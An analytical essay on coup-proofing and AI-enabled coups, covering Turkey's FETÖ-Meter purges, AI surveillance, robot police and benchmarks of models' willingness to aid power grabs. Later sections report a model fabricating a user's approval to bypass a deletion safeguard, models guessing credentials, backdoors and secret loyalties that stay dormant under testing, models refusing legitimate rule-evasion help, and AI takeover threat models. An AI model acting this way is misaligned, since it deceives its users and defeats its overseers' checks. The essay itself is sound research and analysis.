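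In September 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the conviction of Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a former teacher. The court's *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023) records that the judges found a violation of the rule against punishment without law by 11 votes to 6. They found by 16 votes to 1 that his trial had been unfair, and unanimously that Turkey had violated his freedom of association. They objected that Turkish courts had almost automatically presumed guilt from use of the ByLock app, and that defendants had little chance of rebutting this presumption. Yalçınkaya had not had proper access to the ByLock data in his case. The Turkish courts had also held his membership of a trade union and an association against him, although both were legal at the time.

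The court, which had about 8,500 similar applications waiting, called the problem systemic and told Turkey to address it. A Turkish court retried Yalçınkaya and upheld his conviction in September 2024, and he appealed. Turkish authorities told the Council of Europe, which oversees compliance with the European court's judgments, that the retrial had taken the ruling into account. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights again found violations in a case that combined 239 applications (*Judgment concerning Türkiye*, 2025).

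These judgments concern criminal convictions. A government may usually dismiss an officer on weaker evidence than it needs to imprison him, but it still needs some evidence about him personally. In a case about a civilian employee of a state research centre, the European court ruled by five votes to two that a state cannot judge loyalty on purely hypothetical or subjective suspicions. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *European rights court rules Turkey violated fair trial rights over post-coup dismissal* reports that Turkey had relied on the later convictions of the managers who had hired him. The two dissenting judges thought strategic institutions could set a lower threshold for losing trust in someone.

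According to Statewatch and Arrested Lawyers Initiative, no law authorized the navy's unit to collect the data for the FETÖ-Meter, and the unit never sought a warrant, relying solely on an order from the navy's commander. All ten of the navy officers lost their appeals. By May 2021, a special commission had decided 115,130 cases of dismissed public servants and ruled for the applicant in 12 percent of them.

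### Why most flagged officers would be loyal

Even a fairly accurate test will mostly flag loyal officers if disloyalty is rare. Suppose that 1 percent of 100,000 officers are disloyal, and that a test catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the loyal ones. It will flag 900 of the 1,000 disloyal officers and 4,950 of the 99,000 loyal ones. Of the 5,850 officers it flags, only about 15 percent are disloyal.

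In general, if b is the share of officers who are disloyal, t the share of them the test catches, and f the share of loyal officers it wrongly flags, the proportion of flagged officers who really are disloyal is

bt / [bt + (1 − b)f].

If 10 percent of the officers were disloyal, about two-thirds of those flagged by the same test would be disloyal. The test is therefore much more useful to a ruler in units where he already has reason to expect disloyalty. If only 1 percent were disloyal, he would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent for even half of the flagged officers to be disloyal.

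A second test of the same accuracy would also help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Applied to the 5,850 officers the first test flagged, it would flag 810 disloyal officers and about 250 loyal ones, so more than three-quarters of those who failed both would be disloyal. A check of the same man's relatives and bank account would probably repeat the first test's mistake. The navy's query to the intelligence agency about ByLock could have served as a second test if the navy had waited for the answer.

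A ruler might still dismiss all 5,850. That would leave 94,150 officers, only 100 of them disloyal, and reduce the disloyal share from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. He would lose 5.5 loyal officers for each disloyal one he removed, so the purge is worth it to him if he thinks keeping one potential plotter is more than 5.5 times as bad as losing one loyal officer. A ruler who fears for his life and has plenty of colonels may well think so. Fear among the remaining officers can also help him, because those who have seen colleagues dismissed on thin evidence will be careful about whom they talk to.

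This calculation assumes that the purge does not change the loyalty of the officers who stay. If it turned 1 percent of the remaining loyal officers against the ruler, it would create about 940 disloyal officers, more than the 900 it removed. They would have a motive to hide their feelings, and their records would look clean.

How the survivors react depends partly on whether loyalty protects them. In the example it does, because a disloyal officer has a 90 percent chance of dismissal and a loyal one has a 5 percent chance. But if the ruler repeats the test every year and its errors are independent, a loyal officer has a 40 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in ten years. Many of the FETÖ-Meter's criteria concerned an officer's past or his relatives, which loyal behavior could not change. Others gave him a reason to avoid distinguished service, such as a posting abroad.

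The navy's officers were uneasy. Yaycı held briefings to explain the criteria, and one of the former officers recalled a session of more than six hours at which a commander told Yaycı he was making no sense. The same officer said Yaycı spent almost half of a later briefing urging people to confess and promising them a safe way out.

Turkey's civilian investigations spread even wider. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey targeted 2.2 mln over alleged Gülen links* (2026) cites justice ministry figures showing that nearly 2.3 million people had come under scrutiny since 2016. The authorities never opened an investigation into 68 percent of them. The 68 percent is not an error rate, because some of these people may have had real links and some of those investigated had none.

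### What more data can't show

An organization that expects vetting will train its members to pass. Anadolu Agency's *Report reveals inner workings of FETO terrorists' military network*, the Turkish state news agency's account of investigators' files, says the movement coached recruits to hide their religious views in military school interviews. It told them to wear jeans, put gel in their hair, learn popular songs and give shallow answers about religion. One suspect said he had learned to behave like a leftist and had studied a summary of *Of Mice and Men* in case the board asked him about books. Suspects may say what investigators want to hear, but the tactics are plausible. They also take little effort, and an officer with no organization behind him could use most of them.

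In the same files, one suspect said that members with computing skills ran smear campaigns against military personnel, using denunciations that the agency describes as fake. A program that adds points whenever someone informs on an officer will count a false report like any other. Turkut and Yıldız also report claims that officers beat detainees and gave them electric shocks to get names. A detainee treated this way will name somebody, and the accusation then enters that person's record even if they did nothing.

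Informers and analysts also have reasons to mislead the ruler. An analyst who clears an officer may get into serious trouble if that officer later joins a plot. If he flags a loyal officer, the mistake will probably never be discovered, because a dismissed officer can't prove how he would have behaved. The analyst is therefore safest if he flags too many people and reports the enemies the ruler already believes in. He may also have enemies of his own. A former officer who worked in Yaycı's unit said the unit built the FETÖ-Meter on lists that defendants in the Ergenekon and Balyoz cases had drawn up. If so, one faction's grievances influenced decisions about the whole navy.

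The biggest difficulty, which better data would not remove, is that whether an officer belongs to a hostile group is a different question from whether he would obey an illegal order. The FETÖ-Meter looked for links to a movement. An officer with no such links might still refuse to shut a parliament because he respects the law or fears prison. Chávez's agents confused the two questions when they assessed the two generals who refused his orders in April 2002, and software reading the agents' reports could have reached the same conclusion much faster. Officers receive such orders so rarely that people and software have few past cases from which to learn what predicts refusal.

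### Newer AI systems

The FETÖ-Meter added up points that people had chosen, whereas newer systems can find patterns in large sets of records, and language models can read what officers write. Most of the documented systems watch the public. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six of them, including Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It finds that such systems help governments act in authoritarian ways when officials pool administrative records for policing and political punishment, and when users ignore rules meant to keep a human in control. Both practices occur in democracies and autocracies, and the Turkish navy had pooled records in the same way using a spreadsheet. This evidence does not show that the newer systems could identify disloyal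 officers.

In 2019 the South China Morning Post described Zero Trust, a Chinese system that compared officials' records across more than 150 government databases to look for corruption. It had reportedly helped to catch 8,721 people since 2012, but some local governments had switched it off. The system looked for suspicious property deals and payments. Political doubts leave no such paper trail, but in a country where a corruption case can also serve as a political purge, a ruler could use the system to find charges against almost anyone he already distrusted.

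In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump appointees had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's team was using AI to look for messages hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions. The report concerns a civilian agency and relies on accounts of what managers were told. It does not establish that anyone lost a job because of what the AI found.

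Language models can clearly increase the amount of material a ruler can search. If 100,000 officers each sent 50 messages a day, he would need 2,500 people reading 2,000 messages each to cover them. A model could read all five million. But if it wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, it would raise 5,000 false alarms a day, and the ruler would need people to check them or have to act on them unchecked. Officers who knew they were being monitored would write more carefully, as Venezuelan officers had reason to do once Cuban-trained counterintelligence agents were tapping their commanders' phones. Their messages would then reveal less, and the most cautious plotters would be the hardest to find.

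### Which parts become faster

Software speeds up the search for suspects. Once the databases are connected, collecting an officer's records can take minutes, and rescoring the whole force after each new arrest takes little longer. This speed could matter a great deal just after a failed coup, when officers are weak but may recover before ordinary investigators finish. A ruler with a list ready in advance could act before then. But if the list leaked, it could provoke the coup he fears, as the Turkish government says happened in July 2016.

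The Turkish dismissals began before the FETÖ-Meter's unit opened and continued for a decade even after it did. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s post-coup crackdown, 10 years on* puts the total at 26,206 by July 2026, somewhat more than the defence minister's figure.

Replacing people takes much longer than scoring them. New pilots and commanders need years of training and experience, and a parallel force has to recruit its members. A ruler with excellent software might have a list of suspects in a week but wait several years for a force he could order to close a parliament, and even then he would not know whether it would obey.

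## Replacing soldiers and police with machines

A ruler who uses software to score officers still depends on those who pass, but he might not need officers at all if machines could do their work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state without human supporters. They use "coup" broadly, to include self-coups.

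For a sitting ruler, the argument is that seizing power takes many people, who can refuse to help, and that machines controlled by one person would remove this obstacle. A ruler who had enough of them could therefore skip the years of purges, promotions and recruitment needed to build a loyal force.

The machines in this argument do not exist yet. Forethought's report describes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and that can control robots able to fully replace soldiers. It says many researchers and industry leaders think this could plausibly happen within five or ten years, but that there is broad disagreement.

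### How many people a takeover needs

Forethought starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Governing a country takes this broad cooperation, but closing a parliament takes far fewer people. Forethought also notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. In Seoul in 2024, a few hundred soldiers willing to use force might have been enough to empty the parliamentary chamber.

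If so few people are needed, a ruler would not have to automate a whole army. He could buy enough machines for a single night's operation and leave the human soldiers in their barracks, but he would still need them to stay there. A few hundred robots at the doors of Indonesia's parliament would not have protected Abdurrahman Wahid from the troops and tanks massed opposite his palace. Purging officers and promoting loyal ones also keeps the rest of the army from interfering, which a small automated force would not do.

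A seizure of power also requires more people after the first night. Venezuela's government faced months of protests in 2017, and Turkey's government spent years dismissing officials after the 2016 coup attempt. A ruler who had automated only the initial seizure would soon need ordinary police officers and clerks to carry out orders.

### The checks that machines would remove

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence, describes two ways human security forces restrain a government. A government cannot antagonize its forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. The forces can also use their discretion to refuse particular orders, as whole organizations or as individuals.

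Before a ruler closes a parliament, he has to deal with the risk that his security forces will overthrow him or refuse his orders. Coup-proofing mainly reduces the risk of overthrow, whereas machines could reduce both risks. A robot has no relatives in the crowd or unpaid wages that might lead it to disobey. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems, if successfully controlled, do not build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. That would free a ruler from commanders such as Rifaat al-Asad, but successful control is a demanding condition.

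The paper also mentions protest, a check on governments from outside the security forces. It warns that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down early. Even without prediction, replacing soldiers with machines could weaken protest, because machines would not have the reluctance to hurt civilians on live television that the soldiers in Seoul seem to have had.

How much a ruler gains from removing these checks depends on how his soldiers would have behaved. Machines would have added little in Tunisia in 2021 or Venezuela in 2024, where the forces obeyed anyway. They would be most useful to a ruler whose officers respect the constitution, which is usually the case in established democracies. Forethought similarly argues that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal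 too. But legislatures in those countries also have the best chance of noticing and blocking the purchase of an army that answers to one person.

### What machines can do now

The most open display of a security robot by a manufacturer has been for crowd control. In August 2026, NORINCO, a Chinese state arms company, showed its humanoid robot Fuxi with a shield and baton at a robotics conference in Beijing. According to Minfin's *Китай випробовує гуманоїдних роботів для патрулювання та протидії масовим заворушенням* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on reporting by Japan's Kyodo News, Fuxi can spot suspicious people, imitate baton movements and push people back with its shield. Its developers trained it on data from armed police officers. It is still in trials and is meant to work alongside the armed police. Nothing NORINCO has shown publicly indicates that Fuxi decides for itself when to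 use force.

An operator can also control Fuxi remotely, through a system that copies the operator's movements in real time. Each robot then needs its own operator, so a line of 100 robots needs 100 people per shift, as many as a line of 100 police officers. Robots reduce the number of people needed only when one person can supervise many machines. If one operator could handle ten, the same line would need ten operators per shift, plus technicians.

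Remote control might still make refusal less likely. The operator sits somewhere safe and does not have to face the people he is using the machine against. His superiors can carefully choose a small number of operators and watch them in one room. But operators who sit together can easily find out whether their colleagues also object, which is hard for soldiers spread around a city.

Human officers still make arrests. Hangzhou put 15 humanoid robots on traffic duty in May 2026, but Popa (2026), in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, reports that enforcement stays with human officers. One of the robots can recognize an e-bike rider without a helmet and issue a polite warning, but it has no gun and no power to arrest, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). Software can help identify and find people whom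 a ruler wants to detain, but someone still has to go and arrest them, and that person can delay or warn them.

To hold a building, guards have to notice who is approaching and keep them out. Machines can already do much of the noticing. Robots at the Hangzhou Marathon in November 2026 could patrol preset routes and issue warnings, according to a Chinese state media article that relies largely on the manufacturer (Zhang, 2026, *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*). NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* describes a robotic police station in the Bantian area with humanoids, robot dogs, drones and patrol vehicles. One of the humanoids that patrols there is about 1.38 metres tall and weighs roughly 40 kilograms, so two people trying to enter a building could probably carry it out of the way.

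Weapons would make such machines harder to ignore, but a machine that can only shoot is poorly suited to closing a parliament. A ruler who does this usually wants the members out of the building and the public quiet, and a massacre at the entrance could turn the rest of the army against him.

Detention seems furthest from automation. Guards have to search, move and feed prisoners and deal with illness and fights, for months if necessary. NDTV Profit lists duties for the Bantian machines such as patrolling, helping to find missing people and receiving emergency alerts, but none of these guard tasks. A ruler who wants to hold only a few leaders, such as the 14 people named in the South Korean plan, could need only a few guards. Holding the roughly 2,000 people Venezuela arrested after the 2024 election would have taken many more.

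Software is more advanced in controlling communications. Language models can already write and repair the programs that censors use, so a few programmers could do work that once took a large office. The people who run television stations and phone networks would still have to cooperate or give up their posts. Forethought predicts a more ambitious use, in which plotters break into military channels to make their success look inevitable, or an AI adviser used by most officers tells them all at once that the takeover has broad support. If Singh is right that soldiers try to join the side they expect others to join, such a message could matter more than a battalion. It would also require no robots, so it may become possible before robots can clear a corridor.

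In administration, cheap AI labour could let leaders use legal powers that they now lack the staff to use, for example by enforcing minor laws only against opponents. Forethought expects this, and worries particularly about AI systems loyal to a leader inside bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Sania and colleagues find that surveillance and policing systems can contribute to authoritarian control without being centralised, and that their fragmentation lets them escape oversight. But Maduro used judges and election officials because their signatures made his actions look lawful, and a program's output would not yet carry the same authority.

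The Chinese deployments are recent, and most accounts of them come from officials, manufacturers or exhibitions, which tend to show machines at their best. Even so, the authorities say that the robots assist human officers and do not replace them. NDTV Profit cites a Reuters report that the Chinese military is exploring humanoids for patrols, logistics and urban operations, but this does not show that the robots can do the work. Cost may eventually matter more than these trials. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1.

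### Ten units, some of them machines

Partial automation could help a ruler long before machines can replace all soldiers and police. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a ruler who needed at least seven of ten units to obey succeeded 17 percent of the time if each unit independently had a 50 percent chance of obeying.

Suppose, again for illustration, that four of the ten units are machines that always obey. He then needs only three of the six human units, and his chance of success rises to 66 percent. To get the same chance with ten human units, he would have to raise each one's chance of obeying from 50 percent to about 70 percent.

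| Machine units | Human units that must obey | Success if each human unit has a 50% chance of obeying | Success if each has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 10 | 17% | 88% |
| 2 | 5 of 8 | 36% | 94% |
| 4 | 3 of 6 | 66% | 98% |
| 6 | 1 of 4 | 94% | more than 99% |
| 7 | none | 100% | 100% |

Automation helps a ruler most when the troops' loyalty is in doubt. The first few machine units add a great deal for a ruler who has done no groundwork, but little for one who has spent years on it. On these assumptions, automation substitutes for groundwork well before machines replace every soldier and police officer.

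But the human units may not decide independently. Officers who see four units already moving may conclude that the ruler will win and join him, in which case 66 percent is too low. Or they may resent the machines, as army officers have resented new parallel forces, and resist because they expect to be replaced next. The machines' location also matters. Four automated units guarding warehouses would free some soldiers for other work, but one that could hold the parliament's entrance might decide the outcome.

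The assumption that machines always obey is the weakest. If all ten units ran copies of the same system, they would obey or fail together, so a system with a 90 percent chance of obeying would give the ruler a 90 percent chance of success. Ten separate human units, each with the same 90 percent chance of obeying, would give him an almost 99 percent chance, because he could lose three of them and still succeed.

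This weakness appears even before automation is complete. If four units are copies of one system and that system fails, at most six units remain, and he needs seven. He therefore cannot succeed without the machines, even though they are a minority. If the chance that they obey is 90 percent, his overall chance of success falls from 66 percent to 59 percent.

The machines could fail because of a fault, a lost signal, a refusal that the developers had trained into the system, or an attack. Forethought points out that military systems designed in a hurry by one project's AI may share much of their software, so a few vulnerabilities could compromise most of them. An attacker might disable the machines or turn them on the ruler. Someone who can change the instructions of a shared system has to succeed only once, whereas someone who wants to win over ten human commanders has to approach them one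 by one, and any of them may report him.

### Whether machines would obey

Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in the military, and does not claim that they will be loyal to a leader by default. It worries that leaders will push for systems loyal to themselves, that a crisis will rush deployment, and that nobody will settle what the machines should do when orders conflict. In one of its scenarios, developers train robot soldiers to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

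Nobody has published a test of whether a robot soldier would obey an order to close a parliament. The closest evidence concerns language models. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five of them on 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods, including mass surveillance and disinformation, with requests at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent.

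At the hardest level, Hall asked for ordinary programming help on software whose code made its repressive purpose fairly obvious. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database and improved a system for flagging criticism of government officials. In one of the very rare refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to work on code for identifying and disrupting dissidents.

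The programming result matters more to a ruler than the result for direct requests, because he does not need to tell a model that he is seizing power. Human organizations also divide work, so a clerk who updates a list of addresses may not know that the people on it face arrest. The clerk may still find out from colleagues or the news, but a model given only one file cannot. Hall used other language models as judges and had not yet checked a sample of their scores against human ratings, so the exact rates are provisional. However, the gap between the rates for direct requests and for code is too large for small scoring errors to explain.

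Refusals were less common in a larger test. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, sent 24 American and Chinese models short requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. On average, the models refused 3.1 percent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 percent of requests to reduce another party's power, and 23.6 percent of requests to take another party's power for oneself. They refused 41.3 percent of requests to take power from a whole society, compared with 13.8 percent of requests to take it from an individual.

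The requests did not ask for help breaking the law. The researchers left out any mention of means so that a refusal could not be a reaction to the method, and a model could have answered some requests with advice on winning an election. Each test was a single message, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. The results suggest that models treat taking power from a society as more serious than taking it from one person. But a ruler can choose which model to use, so the average refusal rate matters less to him than the range, which ran from 1 percent of power-related requests in the most compliant model to 35 percent in the least.

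A ruler can also change a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives it. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models from the United States, Europe, Russia and China for authoritarian tendencies and found that a simple authoritarian system prompt greatly strengthened them. Only two of the models proved robust. Retraining would give a government that controlled the model even more influence over it.

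Some developers have published rules against this kind of use. Martorell and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately and OpenAI's statement that its models should not erode civic participation. In June 2026, Hall wrote in his newsletter Free Systems that Anthropic was using his test to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 had done better on it. He wants to keep future test scenarios secret because a model may learn the test without learning the principle. He also wrote that the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official could always get around a model's guardrails.

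Refusal does not always protect the lawful side, either. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models for help evading rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, and the models refused 75.4 percent of the time. They usually engaged with reasons the rule might not deserve obedience, but often still refused. If a member of parliament asked such a model how to get past an illegal curfew after a self-coup, it might refuse and tell them to respect the curfew. A machine trained to follow rules needs a way to determine whose rules are valid, which is in dispute after a self-coup.

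### Machines that exceed their orders

A machine can also disobey by doing more than its instructions permit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that in less than 0.01 percent of the activity the company monitored, the model worked around restrictions to finish a user's task. In one case, a safeguard required the user's explicit approval before the model could delete something, and the model supplied a quotation of approval that the user had never written.

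The behaviour was much more common in a test that invited it. When Anthropic gave its models computer tasks behind a login screen but no password, every model tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in every trial. The company found that some of its training tasks had accidentally rewarded this. It then audited all its computer-use training environments and found that around half rewarded cheating or left openings for it. It removed those environments from future training runs until it could improve them.

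In the cases that Anthropic's monitoring caught, the model broke a rule because it stood in the way of the user's goal, not because the model was refusing on principle. An enforcement system that did the same might serve a ruler well, at least at first. If the law required a judge to approve each arrest, for example, a system that invented the approval would save the ruler from having to remove that check himself. Anthropic also found that the model was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify. An illegal order would probably come with such a claim, for instance that the constitutional court had approved it.

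A machine that treated limits, such as the South Korean ban on tasers, as obstacles would be dangerous to a ruler who wants force used sparingly. It could kill people the ruler wanted alive, and human units might then turn against him.

These findings apply to weapons only indirectly, because the tests measured text and code, while a military machine may run much narrower software that cannot assess an order. According to Forethought, today's military AI systems only follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for making sure they are used legally. The operator of such a drone can still refuse an order. If later versions need no operator, that chance to refuse disappears unless the designers build some equivalent into the machine. Commanders may not want them to, because a weapon that judges the legality of orders could also wrongly reject a lawful one in battle.

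The refusals in Hall's test show that developers can train a model to turn down openly authoritarian requests, but a ruler's own machines might not refuse, since he could order them without that training. He would then depend on the people who carried out the order and on those who could later alter the machines or switch them off. Rear Admiral Yaycı's unit had this kind of influence in the Turkish navy using only a spreadsheet. A ruler with an automated force might need the loyalty of far fewer people than Chávez or Erdoğan did, but any one of them could do him far more harm.

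## Getting from a human force to an automated one

A ruler cannot replace his soldiers with machines immediately. People have to buy, build, test, house and maintain the machines, and in the meantime the existing army still holds the weapons. If its officers decide that he wants the new force so he can get rid of them, they have a reason to remove him before the machines are ready.

The wait could be long even for software that carries no weapon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, records that the company was vetted for 18 months before it received clearance to support classified projects. That is twice the nine months between the coup attempt against Erdoğan and his referendum.

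In the earlier example of a new guard, alarm among officers doubled the yearly chance of a coup attempt from 5 to 10 percent, and half of all attempts succeeded without the guard. If an automated force took five years to build and the alarm lasted throughout, the ruler would have a 23 percent chance of losing power before it was finished, compared with 12 percent if it alarmed nobody. Assuming that the alarm lasts five years is pessimistic, since De Bruin found the raised risk in a new force's first year, though each new delivery might renew the alarm. A ruler facing such odds would want loyal officers before he ordered the first machine, so he would still have to do the groundwork that automation was supposed to make unnecessary.

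### The people a ruler would newly depend on

Groups that play little part in an ordinary coup could disable an automated force or use it for their own ends. The older methods of controlling officers have rough equivalents for each of these groups.

| People | What they could do | What the ruler might do |
|---|---|---|
| Army officers | Refuse to guard or supply the machines, or act before they arrive | Purge: retire those who object |
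| Procurement officials | Delay contracts, insist on more tests, warn legislators | Loyal promotion: put a trusted official in charge of buying |
| Developers | Train the system to refuse his orders, or to serve someone else | Parallel force: have a rival team check their work |
| Data-centre operators | Cut off the computing that the machines rely on | Parallel force: keep a second site under separate guard |
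| Technicians | Let machines break down, or disable them | Loyal promotion: give them pay and rank they would lose under a successor |
| Holders of access credentials | Redirect the force or lock others out | Purge: cancel their access |
| Foreign suppliers | Withhold parts and updates, or obey their own government | Parallel force: buy from a second country |

Cancelling an engineer's access to an automated force would work faster than dismissing a general. A dismissed general's officers may refuse to obey his replacement, as Pakistan's did in 1999, but an engineer loses control of the system as soon as his access is cancelled, however much his colleagues like him. Somebody has to hold the authority to cancel access, though, and that person might be able to lock out the ruler too.

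Finding replacements would be slower. Turkey could appoint new generals within two weeks of its coup attempt because an army always has colonels waiting for promotion. Few people know the faults of a particular AI system, and most of them probably helped build it. Egorov and Sonin's trade-off between loyalty and competence also applies here, since an engineer skilled enough to find a hidden flaw could also hide one, while a loyal amateur could do neither.

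A human army can lose the loyalty of some units and still succeed, but an automated force may have people it cannot do without. If there were ten such people, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of staying loyal, the chance that all ten stayed loyal would be about 60 percent. If the ruler appointed a deputy for each who could do the job alone, the chance that every job had at least one loyal person in it would rise to about 98 percent.

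Deputies protect the ruler if others stop work, but they don't prevent anyone from misusing the system. If each person with access had an independent 1 percent chance of turning the force against him, the risk would be about 10 percent with ten people and 18 percent with twenty. The ruler therefore has to choose between a small group that can disable the force by refusing to work and a larger one that is more likely to include a usurper. Requiring two people to approve each action would reduce misuse, but it would also let either of them block it.

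### A new guard or a modern army?

Officers have resented many new guards and militias, and they might resent machines even more. A new guard takes some of the army's money and prestige, but an automated force that can do an infantryman's work threatens his job and his officers' commands.

Armies regularly buy new machines, often because officers ask for them. A general who fears a neighbour's drones will want drones of his own, and he may win promotion by commanding them. A country could therefore acquire much of an automated force through ordinary defence budgets, with the army's support, before anyone thought of using it at home. McMahon and Slantchev's argument that a strong foreign enemy makes officers more loyal would also apply during this build-up.

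Which of these happens probably depends more on who commands the machines than on what they can do. Turkey's Interior Ministry wanted armed drones for the police and gendarmerie, which raised suspicions that would not have arisen if the same drones had been for the army.

An automated force looks like modernization if it answers to the general staff, sits near a frontier and carries weapons suited to fighting another army. It looks like a guard if it answers to the president's office, sits near the capital and is suited mainly to domestic tasks such as securing entrances and controlling crowds. Officers' behaviour would be further evidence. Alarmed officers would probably resign, leak information or obstruct procurement, especially around the date when the army loses command of the machines. They would probably lobby for more machines if they saw them as ordinary equipment.

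A new guard takes months to recruit and train, which gives hostile officers time to act. But machines that the army already operates could pass to the president's office as soon as someone changed who held the access credentials. Officers who had welcomed the machines for years might then have only hours to respond. The safest route for a ruler is therefore to let the army build the automated force, then take it over late, but he needs the cooperation of the people who control the credentials. Officers who foresee the takeover can insist on keeping some of the credentials themselves.

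### Guards without local ties

Rulers have long hired foreigners because, like machines, they have no relatives in the crowd and few friends among local politicians. The Cubans who died defending Maduro are a recent example. Two older cases show how such arrangements can fail or succeed.

In May 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard landed with about 50 men in the Comoros, a small island state in the Indian Ocean, and overthrew the government. He restored Ahmed Abdallah, a president he had helped to remove three years earlier. Denard and other Europeans then ran a presidential guard of several hundred local soldiers with money from South Africa. The guard protected Abdallah through several plots in the 1980s.

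By late 1989 France and South Africa wanted the mercenaries gone, and Abdallah was reportedly preparing to part with them. On the night of 26 November, someone shot him dead in his palace while Denard was present. Denard denied responsibility, and a French court acquitted him in 1999. His men controlled the islands until French troops arrived in December and he agreed to leave. Whoever fired the shot, Abdallah had no other force able to protect him from his guard.

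Bahrain's arrangement has lasted much longer. The ruling family is Sunni in a country with a Shia majority, and it has recruited many Sunnis from Pakistan, Yemen, Jordan and Syria into its security forces. When mass protests began in February 2011, these forces did not split, and they cleared the protesters' camp in the capital, killing several people. They cleared it again in March, after Saudi and Emirati forces arrived to support the government. The foreign recruits had reason to fear that an opposition-led government would send them home. But native Sunnis in the same forces also obeyed, so we cannot tell how much it mattered that some of the men were foreign.

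An automated force has no career to protect, so it would not itself turn on a ruler who planned to replace it, but the company or engineers who ran it might. Abdallah's experience suggests that this danger would be greatest when the ruler tried to change suppliers, especially if he had let his other forces decline. A foreign supplier's government can also end the relationship regardless of what the ruler wants, as South Africa and France did in the Comoros and as the United States did when it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme.

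### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group against the system's official purpose. *AI Integrity* (2026) treats secret loyalties as more sophisticated than two other forms of subversion, systematic political bias and backdoors that make a model misbehave in response to a particular trigger. According to the paper, backdoors are already technically feasible and can stay dormant while evaluators test the model.

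Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar compare a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they warn that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. Officials or foreign adversaries might introduce the loyalty, but the three think leaders within AI projects present the greatest risk, especially leaders who have replaced their employees with AI loyal only to them.

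Their warning is usually about a leader who deceives the public, but a ruler who buys such a system could also be deceived. He may think the machines will obey him when they actually obey the head of the company that trained them, and he probably lacks the skill to check this himself. Testing would only partly solve the problem, because a system that behaves well in every exercise may still behave differently when he needs it. Goulart had the same problem with General Kruel in Brazil, but Kruel commanded one army, while every copy of a compromised system would change sides together. Whoever shapes the system would then have the power over the ruler that commanders of presidential guards have now.

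Developers may acquire this position without hiding anything in a model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that the most advanced systems will first run inside the companies that build them, where some people have privileged access. They worry that a company could accumulate power this way without anyone outside noticing. They recommend tiers of access based on need, and two internal bodies to supervise how the company uses its own systems. These measures address misuse by a few insiders, but their main weakness is that the company's leaders could appoint the supervisors.

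### Would AI make rulers less secure?

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people by threatening punishment and by cultivating loyalty to the nation or the party. Neither works on an AI agent, because nobody can imprison it and it can only simulate devotion. Agents can also move across borders and multiply quickly. He adds that automating work will leave these states with more redundant and disaffected citizens to manage.

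A ruler threatens officers with prison because he cannot see or rewrite their intentions. An AI agent cannot fear prison, but he can retrain it, restrict what it can reach or delete it. He also does not need sincere devotion. Many of Maduro's generals probably obeyed out of self-interest, and their obedience kept him in power for years. If developers can make a system reliably do what its controller wants, its lack of real loyalty matters little to the ruler.

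Veitch assumes agents that act independently of their makers and develop in ways nobody can correct. Anthropic found that its model sometimes worked around restrictions, which is a mild form of this independence. A drone that runs narrow software and cannot copy itself has almost none. Veitch's argument therefore applies more to a ruler who puts general-purpose AI in charge of his forces than to one who buys obedient machines.

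Veitch offers no data on how regimes fare after they adopt such systems, and there is little to collect yet. A test would have to compare otherwise similar authoritarian states and see whether those that handed more decisions to AI had more security breaches, failed operations and plots by insiders. Even if he is right that such systems eventually undermine a regime, one might still work for the few days it takes to close a parliament, and a ruler about to lose office may not care about the long run.

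### Anthropic and the Pentagon

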